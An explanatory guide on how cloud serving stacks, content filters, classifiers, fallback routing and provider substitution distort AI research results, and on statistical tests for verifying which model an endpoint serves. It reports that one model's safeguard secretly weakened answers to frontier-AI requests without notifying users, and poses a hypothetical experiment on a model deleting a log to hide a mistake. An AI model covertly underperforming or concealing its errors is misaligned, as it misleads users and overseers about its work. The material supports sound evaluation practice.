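Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will not change, and that any updated model will get a new ID. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, IDs have had no date, but each one, such as claude-opus-4-6, still refers to a fixed snapshot rather than the latest version. For older models, Anthropic's API also accepts undated aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which point to the most recent dated snapshot.

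Foundry uses the customer's deployment name instead. If the customer chooses my-claude-deployment, a log with only that name doesn't identify the model.

Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the rest of the serving stack. Anthropic says its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. It considers such an update the most likely cause if a model with the same ID starts to behave differently. Where a request runs can also vary, because the "global" endpoints on Bedrock and Google's cloud send requests to any region with free capacity.

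AWS and Google also set their own retirement dates for models, as Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* notes for Bedrock. A researcher may therefore be able to repeat an experiment on one cloud after another has retired the model, though the serving stack will differ from the original.

### Azure's default filter

When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, it runs both the prompt and the answer through separate classifiers, according to its *Content filtering overview*. Microsoft's default settings cover four kinds of harmful content (hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm) at a medium severity threshold. They also cover jailbreak attempts in prompts, and known copyrighted text or published code in answers.

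Microsoft's definition of medium violence includes requests for instructions on how to hurt somebody. Refusal benchmarks consist largely of prompts like this, so the filter can block much of a benchmark. It can also block harmless requests. One customer reported that it blocked an order for a gas detection tube, a workplace safety product, after rating the request medium in one category.

All customers can adjust the filter to some extent, but Microsoft gives full control only to approved "managed" customers. It was not accepting new ones when it last described the policy.

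Language can affect the results too, because Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers on only eight languages and warns that their quality may vary in others. A researcher who compared refusals in English and Swahili through Azure might find a difference that came from the filter rather than the model.

A blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 error with the code "content_filter". A blocked answer usually arrives as a successful response (HTTP 200) with no text and a finish reason of "content_filter". If the researcher requested streaming, where the answer is sent piece by piece, she receives the text up to the point where the filter intervened. If the filter fails or takes too long, Microsoft returns the answer unfiltered, with an error message in a separate field. The same prompt to the same model can therefore fail in one run and get an answer in the next.

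This filter probably doesn't apply to Claude on Foundry. Microsoft applies it to models that Azure sells directly, and the customer question *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026) cites Microsoft's documentation as stating that Claude is not one of them.

### Blocks counted as refusals

Suppose a researcher sends 200 harmful prompts to a model behind a filter. The filter blocks 40 of them, and the model refuses 80 of the other 160. Her result depends on how her script handles the 40 blocked prompts.

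| Treatment of the 40 blocked prompts | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Counted as refusals | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Counted as compliance, because an empty answer contains no refusal | 80 of 200 | 40% |

The 60% fairly describes the whole service, since users got no answer to 120 of the 200 prompts. The model's measured refusal rate is 50%, but that covers only the 160 prompts that got past the filter, and the filter did not block the other 40 at random.

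The model's refusal rate on all 200 prompts could be anywhere from 40%, if it would have answered every blocked prompt, to 60%, if it would have refused them all. It is probably above 50%, because the prompts most likely to be blocked by a filter are often the ones a model refuses most readily. If the model would have refused 36 of the 40 blocked prompts, its rate would be 116 out of 200, or 58%. The researcher can't find the actual rate without sending the blocked prompts by a route that has no filter.

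If she only wants to compare two models, a filter on prompts is less of a problem. It should remove the same 40 prompts for both models, so the comparison on the remaining 160 is fair. A filter on answers is a bigger problem because it removes different prompts for each model and is more likely to block an answer when it is harmful. A script that counts those blocks as refusals would score the model's most harmful answers as safe.

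### Anthropic's classifiers

Developers put classifiers on their own APIs as well. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with classifiers that can decline a request: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The API reports such a refusal as a success, HTTP 200, so a script that looks only for errors will miss it. The stop reason is "refusal", and the response usually names a category. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the answer is empty. AWS describes the same stop reason for Fable 5 on Bedrock. When the model itself declines, it writes an ordinary answer with an ordinary stop reason, so a script can tell the two kinds of refusal apart by checking the stop reason.

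Two of Anthropic's categories are especially likely to cause problems for AI researchers. "Frontier_llm" covers requests that could help someone develop a competing model, and Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. "Reasoning_extraction" covers prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning in its response, for example in a scratchpad section before the final answer. Researchers who study models' reasoning often use scratchpads, so a prompt written for an older Claude model may be declined on a newer one. The request for written reasoning may also be in a system prompt or a tool description, where it is easier to overlook.

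Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that was much harder to detect. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that it would identify requests about developing frontier models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. After an outcry, which Willison describes, Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and began to pass these requests visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8. Before that change, an experiment on AI research tasks could have measured a deliberately weakened model, with nothing in the response to show it.

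Researchers with access to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only in a limited release, can estimate the effect of Fable 5's classifiers by comparing the two models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 has the same capabilities as Fable 5 but does not have those classifiers.

### One run, two models

Fallback, which passes a flagged request to another model, can put answers from two models in one run. It is on by default in Anthropic's apps. Anthropic sends blocked Fable requests to Opus 5 if they concern biology or chemistry and to Opus 4.8 if they concern offensive hacking techniques. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The classifiers also read memory, files and search results, so text that the user didn't type can cause the switch. For Opus 5, Anthropic explains that the conversation pauses instead if the user turns off automatic switching.

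On the API, a researcher has to request fallback. She can let Anthropic choose the substitute or name up to three models herself. Bedrock, Foundry and Google's version of Claude don't offer fallback on their servers, but Anthropic's software library can provide it from within the researcher's program.

Suppose that in the earlier example Anthropic's classifiers had flagged the 40 prompts and a second model had refused 10 of them. The run would have 90 refusals out of 200, or 45%. But the first model refused 50% of the prompts it handled and the second refused 25%, so the overall rate is not the refusal rate of either model. It would also change if the classifiers became stricter, even if both models stayed the same.

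Every response names the model that produced it, so a researcher can separate the two afterwards if she has saved that field. Several details of Anthropic's system make this harder:

- With streaming, the classifier can act halfway through an answer. The second model then continues from the first one's text, so two models write a single answer. The opening of the response names only the first.
- Without streaming, the API discards the first model's partial text and the second model starts afresh. The choice of streaming can therefore change the answer.
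- After a fallback, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour. These turns don't contain the usual marker of a switch, because no model declined them.
- If the second model is too busy, the API returns the refusal instead. The number of refusals can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

The API identifies a conversation by a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of its earlier text. If a researcher samples the same opening many times, later samples might therefore skip the first model as well.

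### Three faults in 2025

Anthropic's own stack has sometimes malfunctioned on one route but not others. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first was in the router. From 5 August, it sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but on 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the misrouting much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% went to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to return to the same server, so some users had far more bad answers than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

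The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. The symptom resembles the gibberish from DeepSeek R1 on Targon, but here the company that ran the servers found the cause.

The third fault was in the code that chooses the next token. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes excluded from the choice. Anthropic had worked around one form of the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. This exposed a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely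 tokens. The method gave badly wrong results only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method.

| Fault | Models | Anthropic's API | Amazon Bedrock | Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% | Less than 0.0004% |
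| Rare tokens | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Yes, share not published | No | No |
| Missing top token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Yes, share not published | No | No |

The developer's own API was the worst route in all three cases. A researcher who found a difference between Bedrock and Anthropic's API that August might have wrongly blamed the reseller.

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the answers were, and its usual evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If misrouted answers scored 10 points lower on a benchmark and 16% of answers were misrouted, the average would fall by only 1.6 points, which most experiments could not detect. The effect on a single long task could be much larger, since all its messages might have gone to the wrong server.

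### Opus 4.6 on three routes

In 2026, a few users informally reported that Claude Opus 4.6 answered differently depending on which service they used to access it. One repeated an example from Anthropic's research and found that the model always answered correctly on Bedrock but only about 70% of the time on Anthropic's API. Another tried the prompt through OpenRouter, with Anthropic as the host, and the answers sometimes began with an unrelated word, such as "cliff" or "pigeons", before the model tried again and gave a number. This user did not see the unrelated words when calling Anthropic's API directly.

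Nobody has confirmed the cause. One of the users suggested hardware, which is plausible because Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic says it aims for the same quality on all three, but Claude could have the same average quality on each and still answer a sensitive prompt differently. OpenRouter might also have changed the request or its settings before passing it on.

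The reports are consistent with Anthropic's statement that a model ID has fixed weights and configuration, since the same weights can be run with different routers, sampling code and hardware. They are weak evidence about how often the routes differ, because they cover very few prompts and the first user chose an example already known to depend on how the model was sampled. That user considered the differences fairly unimportant.

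## Testing which model an endpoint serves

A researcher who suspects a fault in an endpoint can run a familiar benchmark on it and compare the result with a trusted score. This can detect large faults, such as the ignored reasoning setting that lowered Azure's gpt-oss-120b score by 13 points. Detecting smaller faults requires either a very large benchmark or a different kind of test.

### Why a benchmark score is a weak check

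Suppose that a model scores 60% on its reference deployment and 55% on a faulty endpoint. To detect the difference, the researcher needs roughly this many independent questions on each:

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the score and d is the difference, both written as fractions. The result is 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05², or about 1,500 questions per endpoint. The factor of 16 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). By the same formula, a test using the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

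Giving both endpoints the same questions helps, because the difficulty of each question then affects both scores. If one endpoint is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, about 620 questions are enough. But a model can change while its score stays the same, as happened with the quantized copies that solved different problems.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adds that audits of this kind usually use greedy decoding and short answers. An audit that uses greedy decoding checks only whether the most likely token is the same, although most users sample from the whole distribution. Short answers cover little of what a model writes when it drafts a document or program.

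### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin instead collect many completions of the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, from the endpoint and from a reference deployment. They then test whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

In this formula, y and y′ are two completions from the reference, z and z′ are two from the endpoint, E means the average, and the kernel k measures how similar two completions are. The MMD is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the endpoint sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. Many texts call this quantity the squared MMD. If the endpoint matches the reference, all three averages should be about equal, so the MMD should be close to zero.

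The kernel that worked best counts the positions where two completions have the same token.

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| clear blue | dark grey |
| clear blue | dark grey |
| pale blue | dark blue |

The three pairs within the reference sample share 2, 1 and 1 words, an average of 4/3. The endpoint's pairs have the same average. Of the nine pairs with one answer from each sample, three share the word "blue" and six share no words, so the average is 1/3.

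MMD = 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2

To find out whether 2 is unusually large, the researcher runs a permutation test, which means pooling the six answers, dividing them into two groups of three in every possible way, and recalculating the MMD each time. There are ten divisions, and only the original gives a value as high as 2 (the next highest is 0.89). The p-value is therefore 1/10, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level. With larger samples there are too many divisions to list, so the researcher tries several hundred at random.

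Counting matches position by position can miss differences between models. If one model writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, two outputs match in one position on average, whether they come from the same model or different ones. The MMD is therefore zero.

### Eleven of 31 endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and 10 completions per prompt. The test's median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, but its power varied greatly between models. The table shows how often it detected quantization in four models.

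| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test also rejected about 5% of unaltered models by chance, so 6% and 8% amount to almost no detection.

In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers. It compared each endpoint with Meta's released weights at 32 bits and at 16 bits, and flagged the endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31, including every Perplexity endpoint. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded the company, though the team says it did not share the research with any provider before publication.

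Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's completions were also less varied than the reference's, so a different sampling setting might explain part of the gap, even though the team requested a temperature of 1.

The reference deployment needs to be checked as carefully as the endpoint. The standard Llama 3.1 template inserted the current date, but the providers' reported token counts showed that they were not using that template. The team therefore switched its own deployment to the Llama 3 template, which matched the reported counts. Otherwise, the test might have flagged endpoints because of the team's choice of template.

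### Tests with other kinds of evidence

Later tests also compare samples from an endpoint with samples from a reference, but they use other features of the answers.

| Test | Requests to the endpoint | Reference needed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on text | 250 | Samples from a trusted deployment | Tokens or characters at each position |
| Rank-based test | 100 | Released weights on the researcher's own hardware | How unlikely each answer is under the reference model |
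| AgentProv | 1,000 | Samples from a trusted deployment | Choices between equivalent tools |
| Distributional fingerprints | 250 | 5,000 samples, which can be reused | Picks from short lists |
| CertClaim | At least six coding sessions, plus short prompts | Sessions in every permitted configuration | How an agent works, plus other tests' evidence |

A provider could evade a test by recognising repeated, unusual prompts and sending them to the correct model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send ordinary user messages, each only once. For every message, they also generate 100 answers with the released weights, which serve as the reference model. To score an answer, they find each token's rank in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and average the logarithms of these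 ranks. A high average means the answer contains many unlikely tokens.

The next step is to calculate the fraction of the 100 reference answers with a lower average than the endpoint's answer. If the endpoint runs the same model, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the fractions from n messages are from an even spread:

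ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]²

r_i is the i-th smallest fraction. Four fractions spread evenly from 0 to 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02, while 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78.

One experiment measured how well the test detects a provider that uses a quantized copy for only some of its answers. The experiment varied the share of answers that came from the copy and averaged the test's power over the whole range. For a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, the average power was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test. For an 8-bit copy, both averages were about 0.05, so neither test was useful.

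On real services the two tests mostly agreed. The exception was Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service, which the MMD test rejected in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After the team restored the space, the MMD test rejected it in only 21% of trials.

### Choosing a tool or a number

Hidden system prompts can mislead text-based tests in the same way. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the reported prompt length on 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the length the official template should produce, and found a mismatch on 44%. The paper's own test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to send an email, and records which one it picks in 20 such situations, with 50 requests each. It compares two sets of choices using an MMD whose kernel is 1 if two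 choices match and 0 otherwise, which reduces to the squared distance between the two lists of tool frequencies.

AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never reported a difference when a model was compared with itself. The MMD and rank-based tests also told apart all 630 pairs. The advantage of using tool choices was fewer false alarms when only the system prompt changed. In a second experiment, five small models each received three system prompts, one at a time: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service persona of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same in all 15 cases, but AgentProv reported a different model in one (7%), the rank-based test in eight (53%) and the MMD test in ten (67%).

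With only 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval for AgentProv's rate runs from nearly 0% to 32%. The other rejections were mistakes if the claim being tested was about the model's weights. But a researcher studying behaviour would want to know that a provider had added a persona to her prompts, and AgentProv missed the persona in four of the five models.

Of nine real endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and the MMD test accepted one. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right. Five of the endpoints reported more prompt tokens than the team had sent, so hidden prompts may explain some of the disagreement among the tests.

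The cheapest test relies on the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. There are five such prompts, and the researcher sends each one 50 times. A chi-squared test compares the frequencies for each prompt with the reference, and the Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values:

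T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(1/2 − p_j)]  and  p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, so one prompt can reveal a difference even if the others don't.

For the four models whose costs the team calculated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the reference cost at most $0.96. For each of these models, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct across honest endpoints and 15 possible substitutes. However, only one case in 16 was an honest endpoint, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%.

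The same data can show how often a provider uses a substitute. Suppose the reference model picks 7 in 60% of its answers and the substitute picks it in 20%. A service that picks 7 in 50% of its answers is probably sending a quarter of requests to the substitute, since (60 − 50) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. Miao and Huang's team combines all the prompts and options into one estimate. In simulations that drew equally on both models' answers, the estimate was typically off by 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and by less than 2 with 500. The simulations used stored answers, so they don't show how well the method works on a live service whose mixture changes.

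### When an honest provider fails the test

All these tests assume one correct way of running the model, but an honest provider may have several. Miao and colleagues changed only the models' settings. An instruction to answer in lowercase or in JSON made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt.

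In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in services for coding agents, where the provider may choose the system prompt and whether the model reasons before it answers. They listed nine legitimate configurations of Qwen3.5-27B. When they compared honest services with only the default configuration, their own measurements led to false rejections in 68.6% of audits. Across six settings with open-weight models, using four times as many tasks raised the average false-rejection rate from 24% to 37%, because the legitimate configurations behave differently from the default and a larger sample detects the difference more reliably.

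Allowing a wider margin around the default doesn't solve the problem. Three of the legitimate configurations were further from the default than three altered versions of the model, including a 4-bit copy, so a margin wide enough to accept every legitimate configuration would also accept those altered versions.

CertClaim compares the service with every permitted configuration separately. If p_g is the p-value for configuration g, the researcher rejects the claimed model only if

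max p_g ≤ 0.05

If the configurations give p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.30, for instance, she doesn't reject, because the last configuration could explain the results. The evidence includes how the agent edits and tests code, how many calls it makes, and its answers to prompts from earlier tests. A single configuration has to explain all of this evidence, so a substitute model fails if its coding behaviour fits only the configuration with reasoning and its other answers fit only the one without.

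Across 18 combinations of model, agent program and task set, CertClaim never had a false-rejection rate clearly above 5%. Its average AUC was 0.992, meaning that a randomly chosen substitute scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service 99.2% of the time. None of the six earlier methods exceeded 0.77. The comparison favours CertClaim because the honest services used exactly the configurations on its list. A provider with a legitimate but unlisted setting could still fail the test. CertClaim also missed some models made by blending the claimed weights with those of a closely related model.

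Lu and colleagues got much worse results with AgentProv than its developers reported. Their version, rebuilt from the published description, rejected 20% of honest services even in the default configuration, whereas the developers had no false rejections in 36 comparisons. Lu and colleagues suspect that the method doesn't allow for ordinary variation between sessions. Differences between their code and the original could also have contributed.

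### Proofs from the provider

A provider could instead prove that it ran the right model. In the method proposed in *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the full-precision weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and also commits to the logits behind each token it generates. When an auditor selects an answer to check, the provider proves how far those logits are from the ones the full-precision model would have produced for the same tokens. Heavy quantization or a different model produces larger distances than ordinary rounding does.

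Proofs take a lot of computation, so the auditor requests them only for a random selection of answers. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check detects a false answer only 1% of the time. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The measured slowdown was about 1%.

Secure hardware that certifies which program is running is another option, but it works only on certain chips and slows an H100 GPU by about 20%. Researchers can't use either approach unless the provider agrees to install it.

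### What a rejection or a pass means

A rejection means that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference deployment's under the conditions of the test. The cause may be a substitute model, a missing space, a date in the template, a system prompt or a sampling setting. A researcher should rule out the other causes before she accuses a provider of substituting a model. She can start with the prompt length the API reports, because extra tokens suggest added text or a different template. If she tests many endpoints, she should also allow for chance, since a test at the 5% level would flag, on average, one or two of 31 endpoints that match the reference.

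A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. It may only mean that the test had little power, as it did against the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. It also covers only the prompts and period tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the MMD test to unofficial resellers of closed models, therefore warns that passing does not certify a service as faithful. A provider can update its software the next day or treat test prompts differently from other traffic. Tests with short answers may also miss faults that appear only in long ones. For example, the gibberish from DeepSeek R1 on Targon usually began late in the reasoning.

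Even a real difference may not affect the outcome under study. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between pairs of deployments explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences. Conversely, an endpoint could refuse more requests while its answers to Wikipedia prompts stay the same.

A researcher can avoid this mismatch by testing the outcome directly on her own prompts. If the kernel is 1 when both answers are refusals and 0 otherwise, the MMD for a prompt is the squared difference between the two refusal rates. Rates of 50% and 60% give an MMD of 0.01. But this test needs large samples, as benchmarks do. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 400 independent answers from each endpoint. The tests on text and tool choices need fewer answers because they can use any difference, including ones that don't matter to her.

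### Closed models

When a third party resells a closed model, the developer's API can serve as the reference. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's API to check nine of its models on OpenRouter, and all nine passed. The unofficial resellers did worse. At one, the MMD test found that the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. The rank-based test doesn't work for closed models because it needs the weights.

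Outsiders have no trusted reference for a developer's own API, so no black-box test can show which weights it runs or at what precision. A researcher can still test whether the API has changed by comparing its current answers with ones she collected earlier. She can also compare two routes to the same model, such as Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic's API, but a difference won't show which one runs the model as the developer intended. A commitment like the one in IMMACULATE would let an auditor check that the developer kept using the same weights, but outsiders would still have to trust the developer that those were the weights it had advertised.

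## Designing and reporting an experiment so that the stack is known

An identity test can show that an endpoint differs from a reference, but it comes too late if the researcher has already collected her data. She can avoid many of these problems by planning the serving stack before the experiment.

Suppose she wants to know whether a new instruction makes Gemma 4 31B, Google's open-weight model, more likely to delete a log file to hide a mistake. She runs the same tasks with the old instruction (the baseline) and the new one (the treatment).

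### The claim comes first

The experimenter's first step is to write down whether her claim is about the weights, an endpoint or a product. That choice determines, for example, whether a host's faulty chat template is an error to remove or part of what she is measuring. Deciding in advance also makes it harder to test Gemma on a single host and then present the results as true of the model in general.

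### Where to run the model

To support a claim about a model's weights, a researcher needs to run the model on hardware she controls. A rented GPU is enough, because she still chooses the weights, the engine and the settings. In the summer of 2026, one researcher used an AI model to estimate what this costs per million output tokens.

| Model | Hardware | Rented GPUs | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
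| gpt-oss-120b | One H100 | $0.14 to $0.46 | $0.10 to $0.19 |
| DeepSeek R1 in FP8 | Eight H200s | About $3 | $2.50 |

The researcher thought these estimates were roughly right but slightly optimistic, since rented machines sometimes fail to start properly. R1 needs the larger H200s because its weights take up 685 gigabytes and eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory.

An experiment with 10,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each produces 50 million tokens. By these estimates, it would cost $7 to $23 with gpt-oss-120b on a rented GPU and $5 to $10 through OpenRouter. With R1, it would cost about $150 on rented hardware and about $125 through OpenRouter. The rental estimates apply when the researcher gives the engine all her prompts at once. If she sends them one at a time, the GPU produces 10 to 100 times fewer tokens per hour, and the gpt-oss-120b run could cost $70 to $2,300.

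Rented GPUs also cost money while she reads transcripts and rewrites prompts. A sensible compromise is to develop the experiment on a fixed host and rent GPUs for the final comparison.

A higher price doesn't guarantee that a host serves a model at its released precision. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in BF16, but in July 2026 the model's most expensive and cheapest endpoints on OpenRouter both used FP8, while one priced between them used BF16.

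For a closed model, the developer's API is usually the best choice unless the claim is about people who use the app. The main drawback of testing an app is that it is slow. At the rate Wang and Baumann's team set for itself, 2,000 questions take 40 hours.

### Fixing the endpoint

A researcher who runs the model on her own or rented hardware should record the exact revision of the weights and keep the engine in a container, which preserves the version of every program in it. She should set every sampling option herself, including the repetition penalty, so that an engine's defaults can't change her results. She should also keep the type and number of GPUs and the batch size the same, since Yuan and colleagues found that they affect answers.

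On a developer's API, she should use a model ID that refers to a fixed snapshot and avoid names that end in "latest".

Routers need more settings. The table gives the ones that matter most in OpenRouter's current documentation.

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `order` | One full endpoint name, such as `deepinfra/fp8` | The router tries this endpoint first |
| `allow_fallbacks` | `false` | If the endpoint fails, she gets an error instead of another host's answer |
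| `require_parameters` | `true` | The router won't use an endpoint that would ignore one of her settings |
| `quantizations` | For example, `fp8` | The router excludes endpoints that list a different precision |
| `models` | Leave out | The router has no list of substitute models |

The `models` list is easy to overlook. It lets OpenRouter switch to another model when the first is unavailable or when a provider refuses a request over content moderation. In a safety experiment, switching after a refusal would replace the refusal with another model's answer.

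The endpoint's full name matters because `deepinfra` alone matches both the FP8 and the turbo endpoint for Gemma. Some names also need a region. For example, `baseten/fp4` covers every region where the host Baseten offers that version, while `baseten/fp4/us` covers only one. The `only` setting limits the router to a list of hosts, but if two of them offer the model, the router still chooses between them.

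The `quantizations` setting filters hosts by label and doesn't verify what they run. It accepts `unknown` as a value, and `fp4` covers two formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Targon and Novita both apparently ran R1 at FP8, so this filter would not have prevented the problem with Jose's results.

Some settings belong to the researcher's account and don't appear in her code. If she has stored her own key for a provider, OpenRouter tries that key before using its own capacity there. An account can also have a list of permitted providers, and a request for any other provider fails. She should leave suffixes such as ":nitro" and ":floor" off the model's name, because they change how the router sorts hosts and let it use additional service tiers.

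Pinning makes failed requests more common because no other host can handle them. The researcher should decide beforehand how many times to retry on the same endpoint and then report the remaining failures separately.

### Checks before the first run

The first thing to check is the prompt the model actually receives. A researcher who runs the model on her own hardware can have the server return this prompt. If she uses a host, she can count the tokens the official template should produce and compare the total with the count the host reports.

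Next, she should confirm that each setting has an effect. If she raises the reasoning effort, the model should normally use more reasoning tokens, and if she sets a limit of 50 tokens, long answers should stop there. The reasoning effort test would probably have exposed the fault on Azure, which ran every gpt-oss request at medium effort.

Her evaluation software can also change the settings. Inspect, a widely used evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), no longer sends a temperature, top-p or top-k to Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, it omits them and logs a warning because Anthropic's API rejects these settings starting with version 2026-10-21. A researcher who missed the warning might report a temperature of zero that Inspect never sent.

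The researcher should test tool calling on a few tasks with known answers. One task should need no tool, one a single call, and one six or more calls in a row, because the failure with gpt-oss on Azure AI Foundry appeared only after several successful calls. In the log-file experiment, the researcher should also tell the model directly to delete a harmless file. If the file isn't deleted, zero deletions in the real tasks would not be evidence about the model's honesty.

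She should then try to reproduce a score that the model's developer has published, using the developer's settings. A benchmark can reveal only fairly large faults, but those are the most likely to ruin an experiment. For a few models, she can also consult the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in August 2026. The index measures only ability, so a host could do well on it and still serve a model that refuses less often.

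Finally, the experimenter should read some transcripts and look for random words, stray template markers and reasoning in the wrong field. Any of these is good evidence of a fault, but their absence is only weak evidence that the endpoint works properly.

### Baseline and treatment side by side

If the researcher runs the baseline on Monday and the treatment on Tuesday, any change to the host in between looks like an effect of the treatment. She can prevent this by sending two requests for each task, one with the old instruction and one with the new, close together and in random order.

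Suppose the new instruction has no effect, but halfway through the experiment the host installs an update that raises the deletion rate from 10% to 16%.

| Schedule | Baseline | Treatment | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All baseline runs first | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| Mixed throughout | 13% | 13% | 0 |

The mixed schedule removes the false effect, although neither 13% figure describes the host at any particular time. It also lets the researcher detect the update by comparing the first and second halves of the data.

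Mixing doesn't help if the treatment itself changes the route, as adding tools can, so she still needs to pin the endpoint.

A researcher can also include the baseline twice, under two labels. Any difference between the two copies must come from chance or the stack. If the copies differ by 3 points, a treatment effect of 3 points is unconvincing.

### What to save with each answer

A script that saves only answers makes many later checks impossible. Nostalgebraist could trace the illegible R1 reasoning to Targon because Jose's files recorded which host answered each request.

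The table lists useful fields from OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation*.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `provider_name` | The company that answered |
| `provider_responses` | Every attempt, including failed ones before a fallback |
| `native_finish_reason` | The provider's own reason for the end of the answer |
| `native_tokens_prompt` | The provider's count of prompt tokens |
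| `upstream_id` | The provider's identifier for the answer, useful for asking about a fault |
| `service_tier` | The service tier the provider reported |
| `response_cache_source_id` | The earlier answer, if this one is a stored copy |

The last field matters when a researcher samples the same prompt many times. If 50 of her 100 answers are copies from a cache, she has only 50 independent answers. The provider's name doesn't identify the full endpoint, so she should save her request as well. Inspect can record the raw request and response in each transcript, as UK AISI's *Model APIs* explains.

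She also needs to separate content-filter blocks from the model's own refusals. By default, Inspect passes a blocked answer on for scoring, where it typically gets zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this looks the same as a genuine failure at the task. The `--fail-on-refusal` option turns a block into an error. Used alone, it stops the whole evaluation at the first block, so she must add `--no-fail-on-error` if she wants to continue. If she has allowed fallback on Anthropic's API, Inspect records which model answered. However, the API doesn't report why the first model's classifier declined, so she can't sort those cases by category.

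### A second stack

After the experiment, the researcher should repeat its main comparison on another serving stack, preferably one with a different engine. She has to run both the baseline and the treatment there. Pape and colleagues similarly recommend that leaderboard operators test models on both a reference implementation and a fast engine and publish the difference.

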